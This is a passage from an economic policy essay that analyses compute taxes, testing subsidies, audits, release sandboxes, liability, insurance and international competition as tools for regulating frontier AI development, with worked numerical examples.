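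Compulsory audits, as in Illinois SB 315, make testing depend much less on its price. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such an audit as one in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information evaluate a developer's systems and practices and verify its safety claims. It limits the idea to closed models. According to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Anthropic has proposed outside evaluation for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

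In the scale-and-testing example, a compulsory audit yields $200 of welfare, the same as free testing, because the developer still sells 100 units. Making the developer pay for the test stops it from launching the $6 million model that needs an $8 million test. But a developer who captures only part of a model's value may abandon a good one. If the same model were worth another $7 million to customers who didn't pay for it, society would break even on launching it, and with any less harm it would be worth launching.

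The effect of an audit also depends on which companies it covers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer and colleagues (2025) model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. They find that weak safety standards for the specialist alone can make the product less safe, while suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to how the two models treat safety costs, competition and bargaining. A legislature that audits both companies doesn't need to know which model is right.

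### Combining a tax with a subsidy

The best policy in the example was a tax on measured harm, which governments usually can't apply. Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, show how to get the same result from things a tax authority can observe. They start with bottle deposits. Nobody can tax litter, because people drop it when no one is looking, but a shop can charge a ten-cent deposit on every bottle and refund it when the bottle is returned.

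They extend this to any pollution. The government taxes output as though firms had produced it in the dirty way, then pays a subsidy for clean inputs. If D is the damage from one unit of the dirty input, the two rates are

tax per unit of output = D × (1 ÷ q_d)

subsidy per unit of clean input = D × (q_c ÷ q_d)

Here q_d and q_c are the extra output from one more unit of the dirty input and the clean input, respectively. The first bracket is the amount of dirty input needed for another unit of output, and the second is the amount of dirty input that one unit of clean input replaces.

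The subsidy makes firms cleaner, but on its own it would also make the product cheaper and increase sales. The output tax cancels that increase. Fullerton and Wolverton (1997), in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, add that the combination may be easier to enact and enforce than a tax on pollution, and that the two parts can apply to different goods.

In the example, the tax would be $4 per unit, with $2 of that refunded if the developer had completed the testing. The developer tests, sells 80 units, pays $320 and gets back $160. Welfare is $220, as with the tax on measured harm, and the treasury keeps the same $160. The government needs to know roughly how much a proper test reduces harm, but it doesn't have to measure the harm from each model.

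It is better to pay the refund per unit sold than as a share of the testing bill. Testing protects everyone a model affects, so $100 of testing prevents $160 of harm when 80 units are sold but only $40 when 20 are sold. A 25 per cent credit on the testing bill pays $25 in both cases, whereas a per-unit refund rises with sales, as the prevented harm does.

A credit funded by general taxation is only half of the combination, because it leaves AI cheap and makes taxpayers in general pay the deposit. Fullerton and Wolverton recommend collecting the deposit from the polluting industry if only one industry causes the problem. Casar's token tax could be that deposit if developers got part of it back for testing.

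Market power can make the tax unnecessary. If the seller in the example already charged $2 a unit above its costs, it would sell 80 units without any tax, and free testing alone would raise welfare to $220. When markups are as large as Anthropic's appear to be, a testing subsidy without a tax is easier to defend than in the textbook case.

The need for revenue also changes the rates. If raising a dollar through other taxes costs the economy $1.25, Fullerton and Wolverton's formula divides both the deposit and the refund by 1.25, lowering them to $3.20 and $1.60, because existing taxes on income already reduce consumption of everything, including the harmful good.

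Bornstein and Bedi suggest a different deposit for AI, which developers would get back with interest if a model caused no safety problems for a set period. This deposit rewards results rather than effort, so developers can't get it back by running useless tests. But a $50 million deposit gives a developer only a tenth of the right incentive to prevent a $500 million accident. The deposit also rewards developers for hiding problems, and they lose nothing if harms appear after the period ends.

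### Relabelled research, weak tests and friendly auditors

Like an exemption from a compute tax, a credit for safety work encourages companies to relabel other work as safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the credit cover research on "effective human-AI interaction", which includes a good deal of ordinary product design. A company that relabelled $100 million of such work would collect $25 million without doing any new testing.

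Firms often relabel expenses to qualify for a tax break when the reward is large. Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold, and estimated in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of the research spending firms reported. Arbel would have the tax authority demand detailed records. According to Narotzki, the draft would start with broad categories of spending and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour work on capabilities. Starting with a narrow category seems safer. Invoices from approved outside testers are hard to fake, and a credit limited to those would still cover the work developers are most tempted to skip.

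Weak tests are a bigger danger when money depends on the score. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a ranking achieved by an experimental version different from the one it released. Suppose a developer in the example could train an untested model to score as though it did $2 of harm rather than $4. The developer would pay the $2 tax and sell 80 units, and welfare would be $160, less than the $180 from a flat tax that ignores risk. Regulators can make such gaming harder by keeping some questions secret, replacing them often, and retesting the version that customers actually use. They can also pay testers for each serious flaw found, so that testers earn nothing from an easy test.

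Auditors who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

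Governments could copy most of this for AI, with a levy on developers paying into the central fund. Assigning testers at random is harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model and some of those also sell services to developers. Rechecking results requires access that developers don't always promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks for replication because the developer shares material and consults experts but does not commit to letting outsiders reproduce or audit its results.

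### Compute taxes and testing rebates

A compute tax raises the price of testing along with everything else that uses chips. If $60 of the $100 test is compute, a 3 per cent tax adds $1.80, which would rarely change a decision, while a 50 per cent tax adds $30. The developer that tested only to avoid refunds and complaints gained about $13 from testing, so a tax above about 21 per cent would be enough to make it stop testing, even ignoring the tax's effect on running costs.

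The tax also slows the development of more powerful models, which may be harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the paper behind the earlier result on compute prices, write the odds of avoiding a disaster as

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ), with p = B × X_p^β

X_s and X_p are the compute used for safety and for performance, p is performance, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if θ × β is greater than α.

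Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax leads a developer to halve both kinds of compute. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 per cent if θ is 1.5 and fall by 16 per cent if θ is 0.5. If a rebate keeps safety compute at its old level while performance compute still halves, the odds rise by 68 per cent when θ is 1.5 and by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5. With such a rebate, the tax helps in both cases, so the government no longer has to know θ.

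The rebate must go only to safety work. Jensen and colleagues find that giving cheaper compute to a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals can make a disaster more likely, because the developer also uses the compute to compete. A rebate for every chip-hour a company declares as testing would have much the same effect if the company used some of those hours for training.

A fixed payment for each completed outside test avoids most of this problem. With the 50 per cent tax, the government would pay $30 when an independent evaluator confirmed that the test was finished, however many chip-hours the developer reported. A developer that found a cheaper way to run the test could keep the savings. The payment would have to be higher for larger models, which cost more to test, and the government would need to update it as testing methods changed.

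## Risk taxes when developers and regulators disagree about the danger

In the testing example, the best policy was a tax on measured harm. Such a tax can fail even if the government can collect it, because developers respond to the tax they expect to pay, and a developer that is sure its model is safe expects to pay nothing. The fixed lever here is information, since the regulator can see what a developer releases and the damage the release later causes, but not what the developer believes about the risk.

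Experts disagree about the dangers of AI even when they have much the same evidence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who like Hinton have won the Turing Award, think the fears are overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues model regulation under this kind of disagreement. They assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, and that their optimism is sincere.

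### One developer and two periods

In the model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or to a limited group first. Harm to outsiders is proportional to the number of users. The first release may reveal how dangerous the system is, and in the second period the developer can expand access or withdraw the system. The chance of learning how dangerous it is equals (x ÷ κ)^α, where x is the number of first-period users, κ is the number needed to be certain of finding out, and α is below 1, so each additional user raises the chance by less than the one before.

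Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people would each pay $10 per period for a model that costs nothing to run. If the model is dangerous, it does $40 of harm to outsiders per user per period. The regulator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is dangerous, so it expects $16 of harm per user per period. The developer thinks the chance is 10 per cent and expects $4. The chance of learning in the first period whether the model is dangerous is the square root of the share of people who get it. Releasing it to a quarter of them therefore gives a 50 per cent chance of finding out, and releasing it to everyone makes finding out certain.

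By the regulator's estimate, each first-period user costs society $6 on balance. But knowing the truth before the second period is worth $6 million, because there is a 60 per cent chance that the model will turn out to be safe and produce $10 million of benefits. Without that knowledge, the regulator would keep the model off the market. If a share x of people get the model in the first period, the expected gain over both periods, in millions of dollars, is

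W = −6x + 6√x

The expected net gain is greatest when x, the share of users given access, is a quarter. A trial with 250,000 users loses $1.5 million in the first period and has a 50 per cent chance of producing information worth $6 million, for an expected net gain of $1.5 million. A release to everyone has no net gain, because the first-period loss of $6 million equals the value of the information.

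A developer has no reason to hold a trial unless it bears some of the harm. If it does, it may hold one voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos under the name Project Glasswing. In the economic model, voluntary trials are still too large because the developer counts only its own share of the harm.

### A tax on harm that has already happened

A tax on realised harm would charge the developer $40 per user in each period if the model turned out to be dangerous. A developer that agreed with the regulator about the danger would expect to pay $16 on each $10 sale. Its expected profit would equal W, so it would choose a trial with 250,000 users.

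Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the developer and regulator agree about the danger. As in the testing example, the tax works only if the developer collects the system's whole value. The developer in their model does, because it is a monopolist that charges users everything the system is worth to them.

The developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent expects to pay only $4 per user in tax, which leaves a profit of $6. It releases the model to everyone at once and expects to make $15 million over the two periods. By the regulator's estimate, this release is worth nothing, and society loses the $1.5 million it would have gained from a trial. This happens even though the tax equals the damage and the developer intends to pay it.

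In the example, a developer doesn't have to be wildly optimistic to release to everyone immediately. It does so if it puts the chance of danger at a third or less. The regulator could raise the optimistic developer's expected bill to $16 by charging four times the damage, but it would first have to know that this developer's estimate of the chance of danger was a quarter of its own.

### A tax on harm that may happen

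The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate. The first-period tax would be $16 per user. The second-period tax would be zero if the model had proved safe, $40 if it had proved dangerous, and $16 if nobody knew. The optimist could then no longer treat its first-period bill as unlikely.

The developer's beliefs still affect how much it values the trial. It sees a 90 per cent chance that the model will prove safe, so it values the information at $9 million, compared with the regulator's $6 million. It therefore chooses a trial with 562,500 users, more than twice the best size. The regulator estimates that this reduces the gain from $1.5 million to about $1.1 million.

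To correct this, the tax has to include the difference between the two valuations, multiplied by the chance that the trial produces an answer:

first-period tax = expected harm + chance of learning × (developer's value of knowing − regulator's value of knowing)

If the developer bears some of the harm itself, the tax also has to cover the amount by which it underestimates its own losses. In the example, the optimistic developer should pay $5.5 million on a trial with 250,000 users, and a developer that shares the regulator's beliefs should pay $4 million.

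This gives every developer a reason to overstate the danger. If the optimist claims the chance of danger is 40 per cent, it pays only $16 per user, runs its larger trial and expects to make about $3.4 million, compared with $1.5 million if it tells the truth.

Guerreiro and colleagues also derive the best tax per user when the regulator knows only how beliefs vary among developers. In the second period, a simple tax works perfectly. It is zero if the model is worth releasing and takes all the revenue if it is not. In the first period, the regulator has to compromise between developers, giving more weight to those that respond more strongly, much as in Diamond's formula for a uniform tax.

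If half of developers put the chance at 10 per cent and half at 40 per cent, the best tax rate in the example is $17.80 per user. Developers with the lower estimate then run trials with about 333,000 users, and those with the higher estimate run trials with about 148,000. The average gain is $1.44 million, or 96 per cent of the maximum.

Taxes provably fall short of the best outcome, but not necessarily by much. The shortfall grows when developers' beliefs have a bigger effect on the size of their trials. If α is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best tax per user captures only about 75 per cent of the possible gain.

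### A limit on users, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or to limit the developer to a trial of a set size. After the trial, it approves the model or orders the developer to withdraw it. In the example, the limit would be 250,000 users. Every developer would like to sell to more people than that, so they all run a trial of the right size, and the regulator does not have to ask what they believe.

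The table compares the policies for a developer that puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent.

| Policy | First-period users | Gain if the chance is 40% | Gain if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | loss of $12 million | $12 million |
| Tax on realised harm | 1,000,000 | none | $15 million |
| Tax on expected harm, unadjusted | 562,500 | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| Trial, then approval or withdrawal | 250,000 | $1.5 million | $6 million |

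The paper's appendix shows that a tax could achieve the same result if it took more than all the developer's revenue whenever the trial was the wrong size. Such a tax is a limit enforced by a fine, so the choice is between a constant charge per user and a rule with a sharp cut-off.

Some regulators already work this way. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 financial regulators have followed Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which in 2015 introduced "sandboxes" where firms try out products on a limited number of customers. American and German regulators run similar programmes for self-driving cars, and the EU's AI Act provides for AI sandboxes.

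### Where the two-stage rule could go wrong

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which strongly favours their rule. In the example, the trial rule produces $9 million less welfare than the tax on realised harm if the developer's estimate of the risk is right, and $1.5 million more if the regulator's is. A neutral observer should prefer the rule only if she puts the chance of danger above about 36 per cent, which is not far below the regulator's estimate.

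The regulator may deserve more trust than the developer, because the developer makes money if the model is released. Also, when several developers have similar models, the one most optimistic about safety is likely to release first. But officials whose careers are at stake may be too cautious, since the public notices a disaster more than a useful product that never appeared. Guerreiro and colleagues also mention that large companies might capture the regulator.

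The regulator needs to be competent, though more so in the second stage than in the first. In the first stage, any trial with between 100,000 and 500,000 users would achieve more than 80 per cent of the possible gain. In the second stage, if the regulator misread one clear result in ten, approving some dangerous models and withdrawing some safe ones, the gain would fall from $1.5 million to $600,000. If it misread more than one in six, keeping the model off the market would be better than holding a trial.

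A developer also learns little from a trial if its users are unlike the people who will eventually use the model. Giving early access to security firms may show how well the model finds flaws in software, but not how many criminals would use it to break into computer systems.

The rule also assumes that the developer can withdraw the model and that withdrawal stops the harm. These assumptions are reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers but not for one with published parameters. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if even a first release is irreversible, the regulator should permit only models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. In the example, it would forbid the model. A regulator could require a trial on the developer's servers before allowing the developer to publish the parameters.

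*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) shows that the case for immediate release depends heavily on whether release can be reversed. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a danger is proportional to use, so a small trial has no special advantage. Suppose each user gains $10 and may suffer $40 of harm, and the model's two periods count equally. If release can be reversed, immediate release to everyone is worthwhile when the chance of danger is below 40 per cent. Without the benefit of learning, the limit would be 25 per cent. If release is irreversible, releasing to everyone is best only when the chance is below about 14 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman favour slower adoption partly because they assume that people learn about the danger simply by waiting.

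Some of the harm may fall on users, for example if a chatbot manipulates them or weakens their memory. Users who understand this will pay less for the model, which gives the developer a reason to fix it. But if users don't understand the harm, they will pay full price, and the developer will neither suffer the harm nor lose revenue from it. It therefore releases even more than it would if the same harm fell on outsiders. Guerreiro and colleagues find that their two-stage rule still works in this case, as long as the regulator counts harm to users too.

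### How this differs from Weitzman's comparison

Economists usually choose between taxes and limits using a result that Martin Weitzman published in 1974. He considered a regulator that has to set either a price or a quantity before knowing firms' costs, which the firms themselves do know. For a harmful product, the uncertainty is about how much buyers and sellers gain from it. With straight-line demand and damage curves, the advantage of a tax over a limit is

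σ² × (b − g) ÷ (2b²)

Here σ² is the variance of the unknown part of the product's value, b is how quickly the value of another unit falls as sales rise, and g is how quickly the damage from another unit rises.

Suppose the value of every unit is either $2 higher or $2 lower than expected, with equal odds, so that σ² is 4, and b is 1. If each unit does the same damage, g is zero and a tax is better by $2, because it lets sales rise and fall with the product's value. If g is 3, a limit is better by $4, because damage climbs so quickly that the regulator should keep sales near a fixed level even though it doesn't know exactly what they are worth.

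In Weitzman's analysis, a tax is useful because it lets firms act on their accurate private information about costs. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer's private information is its opinion about harm to other people, and the regulator thinks that opinion is wrong. A limit on users works by stopping that opinion from affecting the release. Constant harm per user counts in favour of a tax in Weitzman's formula, but a tax would still let the developer act on its opinion.

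The best policy therefore depends on why developers are optimistic. If a developer has run good tests that the regulator hasn't seen, its low estimate of the danger is informative, and a tax on realised harm would let it act on what it knows. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that such taxes work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two groups don't disagree much. They suggest that America's reliance on lawsuits fits this situation, while the EU's bans and sandboxes fit one where disagreement is the main problem.

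### When taxes and liability do better

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is much more favourable to taxes and liability. His model has two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful. Each suits some industries better than others, and scientists choose which one to improve. Using a technology can reveal whether it is harmful. Everyone has the same estimate of the risk, unlike in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues.

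If the government can tax both technologies on their expected harm and research has no other distortions, the tax produces the best outcome. But Gans thinks governments may find it hard to tax a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. He finds that if the tax can cover only proven harm, liability is at least as good as the tax, and the tax is at least as good as a ban on use. A ban on research is worse still, because it prevents improvements while leaving the existing harmful version in use.

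Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B are each worth $20 to the industries they suit best, and progressively less to others. A does $12 of harm where it is worth $20, and proportionately less elsewhere. B has a 25 per cent chance of being just as harmful, so its expected harm is $3 where it is worth $20. The best outcome is for 32 per cent of industries to use A and the rest to use B.

A $12 tax on A alone reduces its share to 28.6 per cent, because users of B pay nothing for the harm it might do. A tax of about $10.60 would bring A's share back to 32 per cent. As in the two-service example, the best tax on one service is lower when its rival is untaxed. Liability also produces the 32 per cent share, because firms that use B know they may have to pay for its harm. The regulator does not have to estimate B's danger.

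Taxes do better than bans in this model partly because research can make a harmful technology worth using. If A were worth $10 and did $12 of harm, nobody should use it. If research raised its value to $20 without increasing the harm, it would be worth using in the industries it suits. Gans finds that it can therefore be best to put more research into a technology that has already proved harmful. That argument fails if harm grows in step with the technology's power, and bans become more attractive if the harm exceeds the technology's value even after the research.

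The case for liability in Gans's model also depends on everyone agreeing on the chance that B is harmful. If firms put it at 5 per cent instead of 25, they expect to pay 60 cents rather than $3. A's share is then 29.2 per cent, barely better than with the tax on A alone.

### Damages that a company cannot pay

Liability works like a tax that a company pays after its product causes harm, except that victims collect the money. Regulators don't need to estimate the risk in advance, and a company whose product causes no harm pays nothing. But victims have to prove who caused the harm, which is difficult when several companies are involved. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points out that a developer, a firm it hires to test the model and a customer may each control a different part of the same system.

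A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example owns nothing except the $10 it earns from each user. If the model is dangerous, the developer pays $10 per user instead of $40. Even if it agrees with the regulator that the chance of danger is 40 per cent, it expects to pay only $4 per user, the same amount the optimist expected to pay under the full tax. It therefore releases the model to everyone at once.

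A tax on expected harm also fails in the first period, although it is due in advance. The developer can't pay $16 on a $10 sale, so the government takes the $10. More trial users then cost the developer nothing, and it has a reason to enrol as many as possible. The limit on users still works, because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

Compulsory insurance could solve both problems if insurers offered enough cover. An insurer that shared the regulator's view of the risk would charge about $16 per user, plus its own costs, however safe the developer thought its model was. The insurer would also have a reason to check the model's safety. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often simulate how a model might fail before they agree to cover it, in effect auditing the technology.

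But the available cover is very small. Insurers that specialise in AI told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these estimates may be high because the insurers have a product to sell. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, or 0.05% of a $100 billion claim. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it.

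Ordinary business insurance is becoming less useful for these risks. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that American insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risks. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that the exclusions now also appear in policies that cover professional mistakes.

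Insurance exclusions can strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to be careful. A rich company without insurance bears the whole cost of its mistakes, so it may take more care than an insured one whose premium doesn't depend on its behaviour. A small company that would go bankrupt after a serious accident has less reason to worry about damages beyond its assets, and its victims may get no compensation.

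Some people in the industry want the American government to cover the largest losses. If the government did this for free, it would weaken developers' incentives, as bankruptcy does. In the example, a developer that paid only the first $10 of harm per user would again release to everyone at once. The government could avoid this by charging a premium based on risk, but that would be a tax on expected harm, and officials would have to estimate the danger before release.

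## A national tax when foreign developers are not taxed

A government can tax, limit or insure only the developers in its jurisdiction. The United States cannot tax a data centre that a foreign company runs in Abu Dhabi, or a Chinese developer that sells nothing to Americans. This section therefore treats other countries' policies as fixed.

A national tax may push taxed work abroad, and it may also change how fast foreign rivals move and how much care they take. These effects need separate treatment because an American company that trains its model in Finland instead of Texas keeps its staff and safety practices, while a foreign rival that overtakes it may take more or less care than the American company does.

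### Where data centres can go

ITIF argues that an American compute tax would send investment elsewhere and barely slow AI worldwide. It says AI firms are already looking for sites abroad, including in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Faivre and Cen consider this risk greatest for taxes tied to a place, such as a charge on domestic data centres.

By the leakage formula, if half of the work lost to the tax moves abroad and does the same damage there, the best tax is half the damage. This reduction applies to harms that cross borders, such as fraud or a catastrophe. If the harm is a strained local water supply, it ends for the taxing country when the data centre leaves.

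*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on relocation. It models the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States that value is about $10 billion, and the table shows how much various setbacks would reduce it.

| Change for an American data centre | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
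| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, of which buyers bear 60 per cent | $172 million |
| Immediate write-offs for equipment end | $61 million |

Speed matters most because a centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month once it is fully running. Chips and other computing equipment make up about four-fifths of the investment and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

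These results suggest that Virginia's electricity tax will drive few operators abroad. If power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1.1-cent tax raises the price by about 14 per cent and costs the data centre roughly $60 million, about as much as a month's delay would.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5 per cent more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5 per cent. If the same ratio holds for a fall in revenue, a 3 per cent tax on receipts would cost the operator about $510 million, unless it could pass some of the tax on to customers. That is hard when rival sites abroad don't pay the tax. The loss is nearly as large as that from a year's delay, which in the model drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

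Even so, much of the work would stay for some time. A finished data centre can't move, and a new one has to go where power is available. A major project takes about 22 months to start running in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If a company's Texas site could open more than a year before its best foreign alternative, the company would do better to pay the tax. And if fighting in the Gulf delayed projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall about 8 per cent behind the United States, and the tax would be too small to close that gap.

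Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. They also suggest governments could offer faster reviews to projects that accept tax commitments. By their figures, a government that brought a project's opening forward by a year could charge the 3 per cent without leaving the operator worse off.

### When a foreign developer takes the lead

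A tax that slows domestic developers may change who builds the most advanced model, which relocation alone doesn't do. If that happens, the harm depends on which developer takes the lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm is 10 if a domestic developer leads and 15 if a foreign one does, and that the domestic developer has a 70 per cent chance of leading. Total expected harm is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15, or 11.5. A tax makes the domestic developer slower and more careful, which cuts the harm from a domestic lead to 8 but lowers the chance of that lead to 45 per cent. Total expected harm is now 0.45 × 8 + 0.55 × 15, or 11.85, so the tax slightly increases it. If the expected harm from a foreign lead were only 10, the same tax would cut the total from 10 to 9.1.

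In general, the tax reduces harm when

p₁ × (h₀ − h₁) > (p₀ − p₁) × (f − h₀)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a domestic lead before and after the tax, h₀ and h₁ are the harm from a domestic lead before and after the tax, and f is the harm from a foreign lead. The left side is the gain from a safer domestic leader, which is 0.9 in the example. The right side is the loss from making a foreign lead more likely, which is 1.25 when f is 15 and 0 when f is 10.

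The table shows how the effect of the tax varies.

| Harm from a foreign lead | Chance of a domestic lead falls to 65% | Falls to 55% | Falls to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | harm falls by 1.30 | falls by 1.10 | falls by 0.90 |
| 15 | falls by 1.05 | falls by 0.35 | rises by 0.35 |
| 20 | falls by 0.80 | rises by 0.40 | rises by 1.60 |

The calculation so far assumes that foreign developers do not change their behaviour in response to the tax. If they felt less pressure once their rivals slowed down, and took enough extra care to lower f from 15 to 14, expected harm after the tax would be 11.3, and the tax would be worth having. If they saw a chance to win and cut corners, raising f to 16, expected harm would be 12.4. A change of about 7 per cent in how dangerous the foreign developers are is therefore enough to determine whether the tax is worth having.

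Nobody knows any of these quantities to within 7 per cent. No one has measured how much a tax would improve a developer's safety, and a flat tax can stop a developer from testing. The data-centre model shows how a tax changes the value of a site. That is a poor guide to which developer will lead, because a developer can keep its lead by building in Canada.

How much extra harm a foreign lead would cause is mostly a matter of political judgement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress bad news and hide failures, and so to cause an accident. But since 2023 China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before release (Qi 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). Much of that assessment concerns political content, so it is weak evidence that the government cares about other dangers.

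### The race with China

People who think that competition rules out a national tax usually assume a very large f. *Against racing to AGI*, an essay that opposes this view, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who holds it. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to give a decisive military and economic advantage, and thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. If a foreign lead carried harm of 100, the tax in the example would raise expected harm from 37 to 58.6, and no plausible improvement in domestic safety could offset that increase.

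The best reply is that a lead doesn't last long enough to be worth so much. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that AI, unlike the space race, has no finish line. They also argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If so, a tax that slows the leader also slows the developers who copy it.

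Abiri (2025) makes a similar case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. These figures, from early 2025, support both sides. A lead that disappears within months is worth little, which lowers f − h₀. But when the gap is that small, a modest tax could change who is ahead, which raises p₀ − p₁.

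Arbel and Tokson accept that an AI system able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, but they doubt it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to hold the leader back. The whole argument seems to me to depend on whether the lead would last, and their doubts are a forecast rather than a finding.

Chinese leaders may also have a different goal from American companies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a House committee, describes their goal as spreading AI through the whole economy rather than reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Lohn (2026), also in testimony, agrees that China appears to have a different goal, while American companies pursue the most capable systems regardless of cost. That would make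 a Chinese lead at the frontier less likely, with or without a tax. But Chinese companies can have their own aims, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his is AGI. Lohn also warns that China has good reasons to steal American models. If it does steal them, slower American progress would leave it less to steal.

### Developers who race to release first

Economists have begun to model these reactions. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Lian and Schaab (2026), who study AI regulation under international competition and show how strategic interactions between countries affect their incentives to regulate. Jensen and colleagues note that a country may regulate too little because it wants to outcompete its rivals.

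Qi studies the race between developers in more detail in a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed. Two identical developers each choose when to release a model. Waiting makes the model better and less harmful, but whoever releases first gets 70 per cent of the market, so each tries to release just before the other. In the main example, they release at time 0.38, but the best time would be 2.64. A tax based on the model's harm delays release to 0.78 and closes 54 per cent of the gap in welfare between no policy and the best policy. The tax makes developers take the harm into account, but they still gain by releasing first.

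A minimum quality standard produces the best outcome with or without the tax, so adding the tax to it only raises money. If developers have to freeze their models when they submit them for review, a fixed waiting period leads them to submit earlier, which makes the outcome worse than under no policy.

The preprint's tax charges each developer for only its market share of the harm, although its measure of welfare counts the full harm from both models. Charging for the full harm would delay release to about 0.87 and close only about 62 per cent of the gap. A more serious problem is the assumption that more development time always reduces harm. Developers may spend the extra months making the model more powerful, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this raises the possible damage.

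The preprint also models one regulator and no countries, though Qi notes that firms may release earlier in places where a standard doesn't apply. But its payoffs imply what would happen if only one of the two developers were taxed. The taxed developer won't try to release first before time 0.78, so the untaxed one can safely wait until just before then. The first release comes about as late as if both paid the tax, but the untaxed developer makes it. A minimum standard for one developer delays its rival even more, to 2.40, because the rival no longer fears the other releasing first.

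This is the opposite of the usual worry that rivals will speed up. But it requires that there be only one untaxed rival, since two would race each other. The taxing country also gives up the lead, and if a foreign lead is much more dangerous than a domestic one, that harm may outweigh the benefit of the tax.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous on arrival depends on which side of a critical size the market is. A compute tax that leaves firms with fewer resources should therefore delay AGI, but it might not reduce the harm from a domestic lead.

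### Taxing sales instead of data centres

A tax at the point of sale, such as the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, gives developers no reason to move. A developer serving customers in Ohio owes the same tax whether its chips are in Texas or the UAE, and so does a foreign competitor serving them. If the tax cut the harm from a domestic lead to 8 and left the chance of that lead at 70 per cent, expected harm in the example would fall from 11.5 to 10.1.

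The tax probably wouldn't reduce the harm much, because a developer pays nothing while it trains a model or uses one only for its own research, and its sales abroad are also untaxed.

A border adjustment could extend a tax on training to foreign developers. The country would tax imports at the same rate as domestic products and refund the tax on exports. Suppose the United States taxes training at 10 per cent, and a developer spends $1 billion training a model and makes 40 per cent of its sales to Americans. The developer would owe $40 million wherever it had trained the model, and could avoid the tax only by giving up its American customers.

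The tax authority would need a truthful account of training done in another country, and training, unlike a sale, leaves no customer invoice to check. An open-weight model can also cross the border without being sold. The export refund is also a problem, because a criminal abroad can use an American model to attack an American hospital. A refund makes sense for such harm only to the extent that foreign customers would otherwise switch to an untaxed model that does as much damage.

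### Chip controls and an agreed minimum price

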